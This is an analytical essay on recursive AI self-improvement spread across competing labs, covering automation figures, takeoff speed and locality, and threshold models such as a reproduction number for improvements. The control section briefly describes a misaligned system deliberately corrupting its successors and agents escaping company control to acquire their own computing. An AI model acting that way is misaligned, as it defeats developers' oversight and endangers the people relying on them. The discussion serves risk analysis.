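# Recursive AI self-improvement across many organisations: speed of takeoff and control

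## The self-improvement loop and how it can be spread across organisations

Recursive self-improvement is the use of AI systems in the research that produces better AI systems. Those better systems are then used in the research, and the process repeats. By late 2026 several competing companies were working this way, including Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, and OpenAI, which develops ChatGPT. Each company's work can contribute to the others' progress, because researchers read each other's papers, companies buy each other's tools, and a model can learn from text that a rival's model wrote. The feedback therefore has to be understood both within one organisation and across several.

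The mathematician I. J. Good set out the original argument in 1965. He imagined a machine that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one such activity, this machine could design better machines than people can. Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would follow and leave human intelligence far behind. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2026) spells out a step that Good left implicit: the design work repeats, so that a first system builds a second, the second builds a third, and each is better at AI research than its maker.

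Good's argument gives a reason to expect a chain of improvements, but not large ones. If each system improves on its maker by less than its maker improved on the system before it, the improvements shrink. Whether gains build up or die out depends on a threshold that researchers have since tried to estimate. The argument also leaves open how long each improvement takes, and Good wrote about a single machine with no owner or competitors.

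People use the term "recursive self-improvement" in different ways, which causes some needless disagreement. Ord applies it to everything from cases where humans still do almost all of the work to cases where AI does all of it, including processes whose gains soon run out. Anthropic reserves the term for a system that could design and develop its own successor with full autonomy. Anthropic's staff can therefore write that recursive self-improvement has not arrived, while John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell, can say that a kind of it has been going on for years, without the two disagreeing about the facts. Thickstun was speaking to the Associated Press for a report that ran in the Los Angeles Times as *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?*. Ord's broader usage is more convenient for questions of degree because it doesn't focus only on when the last human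 leaves the process.

### One turn of the loop

A turn of the loop starts with an idea, such as a change to the training method, a new source of data, or a guess at why the last model kept failing at some task. A researcher or an AI agent writes code to implement it, then runs small experiments to see whether it helps. Ideas that help go into a full training run, which produces a new model. Evaluators test what the model can do and whether it is safe to use. Then the company gives the model to its own researchers, who begin the next turn with a better assistant.

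The loop closes at that handover and depends little on public release. Customers could not use the models behind Anthropic's recent speed-up. The Indian Express article *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three of them, whose training ended in July, August–September and September–October 2026. Product launch dates are therefore a poor guide to how often the loop repeats.

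People take part at every step, but they matter most at the two ends, where someone chooses what to try and someone decides whether to believe the result. The fullest account of this comes from Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, which the company published in June 2026 and which rests on its own internal data. In the middle of the loop the machines are already very strong. Anthropic runs a recurring test in which Claude receives code that trains a small model and has to make it run as fast as possible while still passing the correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 averaged about a threefold speed-up in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled human needs four to eight hours to get to fourfold. (How large the multiple gets depends heavily on how much slack the starting code contains, so nobody should read this as a real training run going 52 times faster.)

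To test how well models choose the next step in research, Anthropic's staff picked 129 moments in real research sessions at which the researcher had taken a detour. They showed various models the session up to that point and had a separate copy of Claude judge whether the model or the person proposed the better next move. Mythos Preview won 64% of the time, against 51% for the best model of November 2025. But the staff had selected those moments because the human had chosen badly. On another 127 moments, where the human had chosen well, the models won only about 20% of the time. The improvement between models is worth taking seriously, but the 64% win rate is very little evidence that Claude has better research judgement than the people it works with.

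The same division shows in a project whose results Anthropic published in April 2026. Anthropic had a team of Claude agents study whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one, a problem on which performance had a known floor and ceiling. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap between floor and ceiling in about a week. The agents closed 97% of it in 800 cumulative hours, for roughly $18,000 of computing. The agents proposed the hypotheses and designed every experiment, but people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rubric. The result did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models.

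In the self-improvement loop, experiments, the full training run and the agents that write the code all draw on the same stock of chips, and the training run needs a great deal of computing capacity. Anthropic's staff observe that carrying out an experiment now takes almost no human time, though it still uses computing capacity. They expect that if AI took over the whole process, the pace would depend on computing capacity and on how quickly the systems found ways to use it more efficiently.

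Data enters mainly at the training run. Some of it comes from people, and some is text and worked solutions from earlier models. Developers also have records of their own research. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025), from Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, gives laboratories' ability to generate all the data they need to automate AI research as one reason to expect that field to be among the first that AI automates. Data is also where another organisation's work can enter the loop without its consent.

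The time each turn of the loop takes matters as much as the size of the gain. Forethought estimates that training a leading model takes about three months, and that later refinements such as fine-tuning take much less. Ord calls the time for a full turn the generation time, and shows that capability cannot approach infinity at a finite date unless this time shrinks rapidly towards zero. Speeding up one step may not shorten the turn by much, because the steps that have not sped up limit the pace of the whole process. Programmers know this principle as Amdahl's law. Anthropic encountered this limit once Claude was producing more code than people could comfortably review.

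### How far automation had gone by late 2026

Most of the available figures come from the companies, which choose what to measure and how. The best known is Anthropic's statement that Claude "led" about 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. Here, "led" means that Claude completed most of a task from a high-level instruction while a human supervised.

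The Chinese technology outlet IT之家, in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), describes how Anthropic estimated that Claude leads 26% of the company's internal AI research and development. Anthropic's researchers sampled about 15,000 model-development tasks from July's internal work records, Slack messages and other documents, and sorted them into a tree with 542 nodes. Claude then studied how staff carried out the tasks, and a separate Claude grader placed each on a scale from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (full autonomy). No task reached AL5, but more than 90% of the work was rated "collaboration" or higher. The estimate calls for caution because Claude judged its own involvement, and because the figure measures the share of tasks rather than the share of progress. The 26% may account for much less than a quarter of the next model's improvement if it is mostly routine work, or rather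 more if it includes the experiments that mattered most.

Anthropic also reports that Claude wrote over 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026, and that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Its staff say the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Business Standard's *Recursive self-improvement explained* rightly treats the purpose of the code as more important than the volume. Code that trains or evaluates the next model is part of the loop, unlike code for a billing page. Thomas Kwa (2026) of METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that assesses AI systems, asked how much extra research eight times the code would imply. If a line of code is as good as it used to be, every standard economic model he tried implies that coding agents alone more than double a researcher's effective output. He adds that some of his colleagues disagree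 with him.

OpenAI announced in September 2026 that it had an automated "research intern". According to the Los Angeles Times, the company means a system that carries out clearly specified research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled person a few days. It aims to have an automated "researcher" by March 2028. Elon Musk said in March 2026 that each model at his company xAI was building the next with less and less human involvement, though he conceded that the process was not fully automatic. These claims are on such different scales that nobody can compare them. *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development* (Sarma, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), an October survey of the field for the RAND Corporation, found no systematic reporting by the laboratories on how much of their research AI does, and no disclosed system that sets its own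 research agenda or designs its own successor.

The only substantial outside check so far, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), covers only Anthropic. It was published on 5 November after eleven weeks of work with internal data and staff interviews. Since October 2025, scores on Anthropic's version of a broad capability index had grown at 1.9 times their earlier rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). According to Luisa Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, METR judged overall that the pace had doubled, with a possible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and attributed about 80% of the speed-up to Anthropic's use of its own AI. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause, and humans still directed the work.

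METR saw far more than any other outsider has, but Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR acknowledges that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations. Readers cannot check the 80% figure in particular, which is a judgement.

In the published findings, staff who used the most capable internal model estimated, in informal polls and interviews, that they were about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI. Progress had only roughly doubled. The two numbers don't cover quite the same period, and people tend to overestimate their productivity gains. Still, some of the difference is probably real, which would mean that a large part of what AI adds to researchers' work never reaches the finished model because training time, scarce computing capacity or human review hold it up.

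Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at the point where AI-assisted research doubles the pace of progress. In August 2026, the company judged that its models had not reached it. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models of mid-July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) recounts that Anthropic then told investors in a filing of 10 November that it had met the threshold, based on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress. A day earlier, the company had written that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, probably did not meet the threshold. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, since one concerns a single model and the other concerns where the research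 is heading.

### Speed and locality

Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level research ability to far beyond it. Discussions of takeoff often conflate its speed with its locality. Speed is how much calendar time takeoff takes, which might be weeks or decades. Locality is how many projects go through it together. In a local takeoff, one project gets far ahead of all the others, while in a distributed takeoff, several projects stay close to each other in ability.

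Neither the speed of a takeoff nor how widely it is distributed determines the other. A takeoff could be fast and distributed if every leading developer picked up the others' discoveries within weeks, or slow and local if one developer held a modest lead for ten years. But the two are not wholly independent. Ord notes that self-improvement widens the difference in capability between a leader and a rival a few months behind, because more happens in those months. Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky argued in 2008 about whether this is enough to let one project pull far ahead of the rest. The answer depends a good deal on what the projects get from one another.

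### Four forms of distribution

Here, an organisation is whoever decides what to train, which computers to train it on, and who may use the result. The self-improvement loop can be spread across several organisations in four ways.

In *isolated parallel loops*, each organisation carries out every step itself and nothing useful passes between them, so if one closed, the others would carry on as before. This is a limiting case more than a description of any real industry, but it is a useful baseline for measuring the effects of contact between organisations.

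*Parallel loops with transfer* are the nearest match to the leading AI companies of 2026. Each company can complete a turn of the loop alone, and improvements at one also raise the capability or research productivity of another. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, implied this when he defended the redactions in METR's assessment. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports his explanation that publishing what was driving the speed-up would risk "handing out a roadmap for others to go faster". He admitted that he also had a commercial motive, but the worry only makes sense if knowledge of a method would help a competitor that did not also get the people or the chips.

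In a *loop divided by stage*, different organisations carry out different stages, so none can complete the loop alone. A model developer depends on a chip designer, who depends on a manufacturer, and all of them may depend on a supplier of software tools. Better models help the chip designer, and the resulting chips help the developer, but only after each of the other organisations has done its part.

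In a *pooled loop*, several organisations put their staff, computing capacity or results into a common effort and share the successor. A joint international project would be an example. The participants remain separate organisations, but they run one research programme and produce one model at the end of each turn of the loop.

Forethought's analysis is the clearest treatment of the loop divided by stage, although it was written to examine what might drive an intelligence explosion. Forethought distinguishes three feedback loops. AI can improve software, meaning training methods, data and everything else apart from the chips. It can improve chip technology by doing the research now done at firms such as NVIDIA, TSMC and ASML. With robots, it can also build the factories and produce more chips. Forethought calls its numbers very rough and sets aside obstacles such as regulation and war. In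 the table, "effective compute" is computing power adjusted for how efficiently the software uses it.

| Feedback loop | Delay before a gain returns | Chance that this loop alone makes progress accelerate | Room for growth in effective compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Months, to train a new model | About 50% | About 12 factors of ten |
| Chip technology | Many months, to adapt factories and print new chips | About 65% | About 6 factors of ten |
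| Chip production | Years, to build new factories | About 80% | About 5 factors of ten, with energy captured on Earth |

The software loop alone could drive what Forethought calls a software intelligence explosion. Software and chip technology together could drive an AI-technology explosion, which has about a 75% chance of accelerating. All three loops together could drive a full-stack explosion, which has about a 90% chance of accelerating. A loop accelerates if doubling the research effort more than doubles the output. For software, the central estimate is 1.2 doublings of output per doubling of effort, but the plausible range is 0.4 to 3.6, so the evidence is consistent with the loop either fading or taking off.

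If software improvements alone can sustain the loop, a laboratory can run all of it on chips it already has, without the other firms in the supply chain, for as long as the software gains last. Otherwise, no laboratory can run the loop alone, however far ahead its models are. Whether takeoff has to involve many organisations therefore depends partly on how quickly returns in software diminish, and as of late 2026 the two outcomes seem about equally likely.

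### Hard cases

Suppose a laboratory writes its training code with a rival's coding agent. Every time the rival improves the agent, the laboratory's research gets faster, so there is certainly transfer. Whether the rival is also a stage in the laboratory's loop depends on what would happen if it cut off access. If the laboratory would switch to its own agent and carry on somewhat more slowly, it has a complete loop with outside help. If its research would more or less stop, it has only part of a loop, and the rival supplies the rest. The same commercial contract could fit either case, and the laboratory could move from the first to the second as its staff lose the habit of working without the tool. The influence may also run one way only. The arrangement doesn't speed up the rival's own progress unless the rival learns something from the laboratory or uses the money it earns to do so.

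When a follower trains its model on a leader's outputs, the leader's improvements transfer to the follower as data, whether or not the leader agrees, and the follower's model becomes more capable. If the follower only sells that model and does no research with it, the follower has no self-improvement loop. Once the model starts doing the follower's own research, the follower has a parallel loop with transfer. A follower that can improve only by copying will have trouble passing the leader, because it has nothing left to copy once it catches up.

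A laboratory that runs thousands of agents is still one organisation, although people sometimes describe it as a society of researchers. The agents in Anthropic's supervision experiment worked in parallel and shared findings, but one company chose their problem, paid for their computing and could have switched them all off, so the loop was not distributed across organisations. This classification assumes that the company controls its agents. Agents that had escaped its control and were acquiring their own computing capacity would have to count as a separate party. It is odd to call them an organisation, but the alternative is to attribute to the company decisions that it no longer makes.

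A single developer can spread a training run over several data centres, perhaps in several countries, and still decide everything about it. Its control might be weaker if it rents the buildings and chips from a cloud company. That company can refuse service, and to that extent the loop is divided by stage. An inspector or a regulator would also have more sites and companies to approach.

### Three senses of control

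Someone who asks whether such a loop is controllable may have different things in mind, and an arrangement that secures one can undermine another.

Control may mean the ability to slow the loop down or stop it. At the end of November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that for 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier, the company will not use it for research aimed at making later models more capable. This small measure delays the handover step and lengthens each turn of the loop by up to two weeks. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical commentary, objects that Anthropic itself decides what counts as capability research and what counts as safety research, which the rule exempts. The objection is fair. Even if Anthropic followed the rule perfectly, it would slow only one loop among several, and a company that could stop its own loop would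 still be far from able to stop the loop across all organisations.

They may also mean that the AI systems themselves remain under human direction. A developer can fail at this even with an excellent off switch, if it never notices that it should use the switch. To give an idea of the scale of monitoring, Anthropic's real-time system checked over a billion agent decisions in August 2026 and blocked about 0.002% of them. A second system flags around 100,000 transcripts each week, of which roughly 50 go to a human. Errors of direction are especially serious in a loop because later systems can inherit them. Ord warns that a single misaligned system (one whose aims differ from those of its developers) could deliberately corrupt every system after it. Sarma and colleagues point out that an attacker who compromised an internal research agent could have a similar influence on later models. When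 loops are linked, such a fault may spread along with the improvements, for instance into a follower's model that has learned from the leader's outputs.

In the remaining sense, control means that no company, government or individual gains power that nobody else can check. A laboratory with wholly obedient AI systems and a reliable off switch would have control in the other two senses, but it might still gain unchecked power. Forethought links this danger to how the loop is divided. A software explosion would most likely come first in the United States and would concentrate power among the owners of the chips and algorithms. If chip technology also has to improve, firms in Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands would share that power, because the loop could not continue without them. A full-stack explosion would spread power more widely across the industrial base and might involve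 China and the Gulf states.

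## When progress becomes self-amplifying

Good's argument does not settle whether the improvements in a chain get larger or smaller. Two papers from the second half of 2026 express the answer as a number that researchers could in principle measure. Both begin with a single developer and put the boundary between the two cases at 1.

### The condition for one laboratory

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) builds its model around algorithmic efficiency, which measures how little computing a laboratory needs to reach a given level of capability. Efficiency doubles if a new training method gets the same result from half the computing. Progress accelerates by itself if efficiency grows at a faster percentage rate the higher it already is, while the laboratory's staff, chips and data stay the same.

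Researchers use elasticities to find out when progress becomes self-amplifying. An elasticity is the percentage change in one quantity that follows from a 1% change in another. The relevant one here is the elasticity of new algorithmic improvement with respect to existing efficiency. If a laboratory's algorithms become 1% more efficient and it then finds 1% more improvement each month, the monthly improvement is the same fraction of a slightly larger total, so the growth rate doesn't change. If it finds 1.2% more, the growth rate rises, and keeps rising as long as the elasticity stays above 1. If it finds 0.8% more, the growth rate falls.

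Existing efficiency affects new discoveries in two ways. The direct effect is mixed, because earlier discoveries give researchers something to build on but also use up the easy ideas. Economists have found that the elasticity of this direct effect is well below 1 in industries from farming to semiconductors. Higher efficiency also has an indirect effect, because it produces a more capable AI model, which helps to find the next improvement.

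Strengths multiply along a route. If 1% more efficiency gives 2% more capability, and 1% more capability gives 0.3% more discovery, the route through the AI has a strength of 0.6. The separate routes then add up. With a direct elasticity of 0.3 the total is 0.9, and progress gradually loses speed unless the laboratory adds people or chips. With a direct elasticity of 0.5 the total is 1.1, and progress speeds up without them. (These numbers are only there to show the arithmetic.)

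Full automation is neither necessary nor sufficient to meet this condition. A laboratory could automate all its research and still see progress slow down, if good ideas became scarce faster than the AI got better at finding them. Cunningham and colleagues make this point against Good. A laboratory that keeps people at every step could still be above the threshold.

### Nine per cent against fifteen

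Cunningham and colleagues measure capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests of AI models. They estimate that a one-point rise on this index would have to increase a laboratory's research productivity by 15% for progress to sustain its own acceleration.

The figure comes from two inputs. First, algorithmic efficiency has roughly tripled each year, and so have the staff and computing that companies put into research, so a given percentage increase in research effort has brought about the same percentage increase in efficiency. Second, multiplying efficiency by about 2.7 (one unit on a natural logarithmic scale) adds about 6.5 points to the index, so one point corresponds to 1/6.5, or about 0.15, of a unit. For example, Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7, so under these assumptions Anthropic would have met the condition if switching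 from 4.7 to 4.8 had made its research 15% more productive.

Anthropic's models gained 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, and Opus 4.8. At the start of that period, studies had found no clear benefit from AI in software engineering. By April 2026, Anthropic's engineers reported in a survey that Claude made them about four times as productive. A fourfold productivity gain over 16 points is about 9% per point. From this, Cunningham and colleagues tentatively conclude that the feedback was not yet strong enough to make progress self-amplifying, though they think it was getting stronger.

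This comparison mixes industry-wide data with data from one company, so it is unclear whether it describes a single laboratory or the whole field. The 15% threshold is based on data from across the industry, including yearly growth in algorithmic efficiency, in staff at several companies and in the world's stock of AI chips. The 9% is based on self-reports from one company's engineers, and Cunningham and colleagues apply the result to that company. Laboratories learn from each other, so part of the efficiency growth in the industry data reached each laboratory from outside. A laboratory that increased its research effort while its rivals did not would gain less than those data suggest, so the true threshold for a single laboratory is probably higher than 15%. Cunningham and colleagues do not correct for this.

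Both percentages are uncertain for other reasons too. Cunningham and colleagues call the fourfold figure "very likely" an overestimate. Even if it were accurate, total research effort would rise by less than fourfold, because research needs chips as well as engineers. They cite one estimate that salaries make up about a third of the cost of training a model. If that share holds for research in general, the 9% shrinks to about 3%, a fifth of what the loop would need. Ramez Naam, a science fiction author and technology forecaster, reaches a similar view from the same model in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026). He thinks the loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself, though he adds that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI and that he could be doing so too.

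Other choices would push the result the opposite way. Cunningham and colleagues list estimates of algorithmic progress as high as tenfold a year. They don't work out the threshold for that case, but with everything else unchanged it would fall to about 7%, and the average gain of 9% per point would be enough. An average also doesn't show whether gains rose late in the period. If engineers' productivity had doubled over the first 12 points and doubled again over the last four, each of those last four points would have been worth about 19%. The calculation is therefore some evidence that the loop fell short of the threshold on average between early 2025 and the spring of 2026, but poor evidence about where it stood at the end of 2026.

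Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* gives a higher estimate, concluding that AI software has probably been improving faster than the research effort behind it has been growing. This conclusion applies to a laboratory that has already automated all its research, where 1% more efficiency means 1% more AI researchers running on the same chips. The loop sustains itself if 1% more research effort produces more than 1% more efficiency, a return above 1. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* describes this as the conventional model, but argues that limits to parallel research could still delay the acceleration. Cunningham and colleagues' inputs put the return on research effort at almost exactly 1, and Forethought's central estimate is only slightly higher, at 1.2. Today's half-automated loop could be well short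 of the threshold, and a fully automated one could still pass it.

### The reproduction number

An infection spreads if each case causes more than one further case. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, published in August, treats improvements in AI the same way and defines a reproduction number, R:

**R = (closure × gain) / hardening**

He measures capability by how far the cost of completing a fixed set of research tasks has fallen, on a logarithmic scale, so that equal steps are equal percentage reductions. *Gain* is the amount by which a small step up this scale could raise the productivity of later research. *Closure* is the fraction of that potential which survives testing, training and deployment and affects a successor system. *Hardening* is the rate at which further improvements become harder to find as capability advances. Above 1, a small improvement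 leads to a larger one later, while below 1 its effects die away.

Closure is easy to confuse with autonomy. Closure is low if AI agents work without supervision but most of their results fail evaluation. It can be high in a laboratory where people check every result, if they check quickly and put the good ones to use. Low closure would explain part of the gap METR found at Anthropic between staff's estimates of their own productivity and the pace of progress.

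Burtsev calls his threshold "closely related" to that of Cunningham and colleagues. The two are the same if there is no delay between an improvement and its return. Neither paper shows this, but it follows from a little algebra. In Burtsev's model, each small step in capability slows progress in proportion to hardening and speeds it up in proportion to the product of closure and gain. Progress therefore gets faster as capability rises if that product is larger than hardening. On a logarithmic scale, the speed of progress is a percentage growth rate, so this is the self-sustaining acceleration that Cunningham and colleagues define.

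In terms of elasticities, closure times gain is the strength of the route through the AI, and hardening is 1 minus the direct elasticity. In the earlier example with a total elasticity of 0.9, R is 0.6 / 0.7, or about 0.86. When the total is 1.1, R is 0.6 / 0.5, or 1.2. R and the total elasticity have different values but are always on the same side of 1.

The 9% estimate translates into an R of about 0.56. (Burtsev does not make this calculation.) An improvement of one unit would then lead to a further 0.56 units, those would lead to 0.32, and so on, for a total of about 2.3 units. Feedback below the threshold can more than double the effect of a discovery. In one of Burtsev's simulations, R never reaches 1, but the feedback still brings a distant milestone forward by 22 years.

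### Spending, hardening and the length of a cycle

One might expect a laboratory to cross the threshold by spending more. In Burtsev's model it cannot do so by spending alone. If a laboratory gets slightly ahead of the path it would otherwise have followed, and there is no delay, its extra capability grows at a rate equal to

**pace of research × (closure × gain − hardening)**

More money and chips raise the pace, which multiplies the whole bracket. If the bracket is negative, a faster pace only makes the extra capability fade sooner, because the laboratory reaches the harder problems sooner. Customers and competitors still see faster total progress. The speed of progress is therefore weak evidence of whether R is above or below 1, and METR's finding that Anthropic's pace had doubled does not settle the question.

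Money can move the threshold indirectly. If a shortage of chips is holding up good ideas, buying chips lets more of those ideas reach the next model, which raises closure. Money can also become part of the loop when a better model earns more revenue and the company spends it on computing that improves the next model. Cunningham and colleagues add such routes to their model, and these can carry a system over the threshold when the algorithmic route is too weak by itself. A single large investment does not have this effect, because its size does not depend on how good the model has become.

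R can rise above 1 as AI takes on more of the work and closure increases, but it can later fall back. Burtsev supposes that each research paradigm has a limit, and that hardening rises towards infinity as capability approaches it. In his "weak supercritical" simulation, R starts at 0.75. His formula gives a peak of about 1.06, and R drops below 1 again when capability has covered about 30% of the distance to the limit. Burtsev places artificial general intelligence, meaning broad competence across important tasks, at 50% of that distance and superintelligence at 80%. The simulated developer reaches them after 24 and 96 years without any feedback, and after about 13 and 25 years with the weak feedback. These times depend on values that Burtsev chose for illustration, and much of the speed-up comes from feedback while R was below 1. A new architecture could also move the limit outwards and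 push R above 1 again.

Cunningham and colleagues reach a similar result by another path, which they call a growth spurt. Suppose that training a model takes two steps, each half the cost, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if AI makes that step almost free, the total cost only halves, and further progress depends on improving the other step. They report a METR experiment in which agents tried to speed up the training of a small language model. The agents found cheap improvements at first, but their results levelled off once a run had cost a few thousand dollars, whereas spending on human researchers kept producing gains for longer.

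An acceleration could also stay narrow. AI that is good at optimising code might keep improving the algorithms behind that skill, while the abilities that matter to most of the economy advance at their old rate. The threshold for algorithmic efficiency would be the same, but someone watching the wider economy might see very little change.

The length of a cycle sets a limit of another kind. With a delay, an improvement can multiply by at most R each time it goes round the loop, however fast research is between one handover and the next. In Burtsev's model, the growth rate of the extra capability therefore cannot exceed

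**(natural logarithm of R) / cycle time**

If R is 1.5, each cycle can multiply a small lead by at most 1.5. Two six-month cycles can therefore multiply it by up to 2.25 in a year, while a single twelve-month cycle can multiply it by up to 1.5. Because the natural logarithm of 1.5 is about 0.405, these limits correspond to continuous growth rates of 0.81 and 0.41 a year.

A laboratory needs a very fast pace to get near the cap. The figures below come from solving Burtsev's equation for R = 1.5, with the starting pace set so that hardening alone would shrink a small lead at a rate of 1 a year. He does not publish these values.

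| Pace of research | Growth rate with no delay | Growth rate with a six-month cycle |
|---|---|---|
| Starting pace | 0.5 a year | 0.29 a year |
| Twice as fast | 1.0 a year | 0.43 a year |
| Ten times as fast | 5.0 a year | 0.68 a year |
| No limit | No limit | 0.81 a year |

Ten times the pace makes a small lead grow ten times as fast if there is no delay, but only a little over twice as fast with a six-month cycle.

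The cap assumes that R and the cycle time stay constant. If each cycle improves capability by a larger factor than the one before, growth can be faster than exponential even with a fixed cycle time. Ord thinks cycle time probably has a floor, because the parts of the work that take only seconds, such as rewriting the software around a fixed model, contribute too little by themselves, and the parts that contribute most take months. He therefore finds it plausible that growth would speed up while automation was shortening the cycle, then settle at a much faster exponential rate, and later level off.

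### Several laboratories

Improvements at one laboratory can also help research at another. To include this, Burtsev replaces the single number R with a table of numbers, the matrix K. Each row is a laboratory that receives help, and each column is a laboratory where an improvement began. Each entry is the realised gain the row's laboratory gets from the column's, divided by the hardening the row's laboratory faces. The diagonal entries are therefore the laboratories' own reproduction numbers.

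Take three equal laboratories, A, B and C, each with a value of 0.7 of its own and a transfer of 0.2 from each of the others. (This example is not Burtsev's, but it follows his rules.)

| | From A | From B | From C |
|---|---|---|---|
| To A | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| To B | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| To C | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.7 |

Whether this network amplifies improvements depends on the matrix's spectral radius, which is its largest eigenvalue because none of the entries are negative. If a small improvement at any laboratory goes round the network many times, it typically ends up divided among the laboratories in fixed proportions, and each further round multiplies it by the spectral radius. Burtsev uses this factor as the network's reproduction number. In the example, all three laboratories are alike, so it equals the sum of any row: 0.7 + 2 × 0.2 = 1.1.

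Here is what happens to one unit of improvement that starts at A, with and without contact between A and the others.

| Round | A with no contact | A | B | C | Total in the network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 1.10 |
| 2 | 0.49 | 0.57 | 0.32 | 0.32 | 1.21 |
| 3 | 0.34 | 0.53 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 1.33 |

The improvement would die away in A, B or C alone, but together they make it grow by 10% a round. Burtsev proves the general result that a network without delays amplifies small improvements when the spectral radius is above 1, and that this can happen even when every laboratory's own value is below 1. Since pace does not appear in K, laboratories cannot cross this threshold just by spending more, even if some spend far more than others.

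A network only slightly above the threshold can be hard to recognise. In the example, A's share falls for the first three rounds and takes 12 rounds, or six years at two rounds a year, to climb back above the one unit A started with. For most of that time, an engineer at A who tracked only A's research might reasonably conclude that the loop was fading.

The measured value would also depend on which data the observer used. An experiment inside A, with progress at B and C frozen, would give 0.7, while industry-wide data would give close to 1.1. This is why the mixture in Cunningham and colleagues' estimate matters in practice. A threshold built from industry data already includes some of the help that laboratories give each other, so it is better evidence about the network than about Anthropic.

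The reproduction number also depends on how many laboratories there are. With only A and B it is 0.7 + 0.2 = 0.9, and the network does not amplify. A third laboratory raises it to 1.1, which is over the threshold, and a fourth would raise it to 1.3 if every transfer stayed at 0.2. The transfers would probably shrink, because a fourth laboratory working on the same problems would rediscover much of what the other three had found, and its researchers have limited time to read everyone else's results. If each laboratory can absorb at most 0.4 in total from the others, the reproduction number stays at 1.1 however many more join.

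### Networks of industries

Economists had worked out the same mathematics a few months earlier for a network of research sectors instead of companies. Their paper, *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026), published in April as a National Bureau of Economic Research working paper, uses a semi-endogenous growth model, in which ideas get harder to find and steady growth normally requires ever more research effort. An advance in one sector raises the productivity of research in others, as when better software speeds up chip design. Higher output also pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive if these technological and economic feedbacks are together strong enough to overcome diminishing returns. Cunningham and colleagues restate this condition as a largest eigenvalue above 1.

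In a simple simulation based on recent trends in AI, Davidson and colleagues fully automate software research and automate just 5% of research in other sectors. Simulated output then grows towards infinity within six years. Bottlenecks don't overturn this result if automation spreads to further tasks quickly enough. The low 5% figure suggests that even a weak link between two feedback loops can add a lot to growth.

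The six-year figure should be treated with caution because it comes from equations in which every improvement feeds back instantly, which allows output to become infinite at a specific date. By Ord's argument about cycle time, the same feedbacks with a fixed delay would produce very fast growth but no such date. The result also doesn't automatically carry over to competing AI companies. Two AI laboratories often discover the same thing, whereas chip designers and software researchers discover different things, so nearly everything that passes between them is new to the recipient.

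### Copying and better research

Burtsev acknowledges that nobody has yet directly estimated gain, closure, hardening or the transfers in K, including those in the closed, open and global networks he simulates. Some of the missing data would be easy to collect. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that laboratories ask their research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing, or both. They also found no public data on how much companies spend on running AI for their own research, and want companies to publish those figures.

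The matrix has a second limitation that better data would not remove. It describes small changes near a particular state of the industry, over a period in which the gains and the hardening barely change. It is a reasonable tool for testing whether a small improvement spreads and grows, but it is much less reliable for tracking a leader and a distant follower over several years, because what the follower can learn depends on how far behind it is.

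The most serious difficulty is that every transfer in K counts as a gain in research productivity, but much of what passes between AI companies is copying, which has a different effect. Suppose a leader gains 10 points a year on some capability index, and a follower would gain 6 on its own. The follower also copies the leader's methods, which closes half of the remaining gap each year. The gap settles at 8 points, where copying adds 4 points a year and the follower also gains 10. The follower now progresses two thirds faster than it would alone, while the leader's pace is unchanged. Someone who looked only at the follower could easily mistake this speed-up for self-amplification. Neither Burtsev nor Cunningham and colleagues model this case.

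Exchanging discoveries speeds up even the leading laboratory if the discoveries are different. If two laboratories each find ten useful improvements a year, and half of each one's finds are new to the other, both can use 15. If they find the same ten, neither gains from the exchange. Similarly, when one laboratory builds software that lets researchers run experiments in half the time, every laboratory that adopts it does research faster, including one that was already ahead.

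Even this kind of exchange does not necessarily make the network self-amplifying. Going from 10 improvements a year to 15 raises the pace, which does not affect the threshold. The transfers in K are larger only if a laboratory that becomes more capable has more to give the others, for instance because its better AI finds more improvements they can use.

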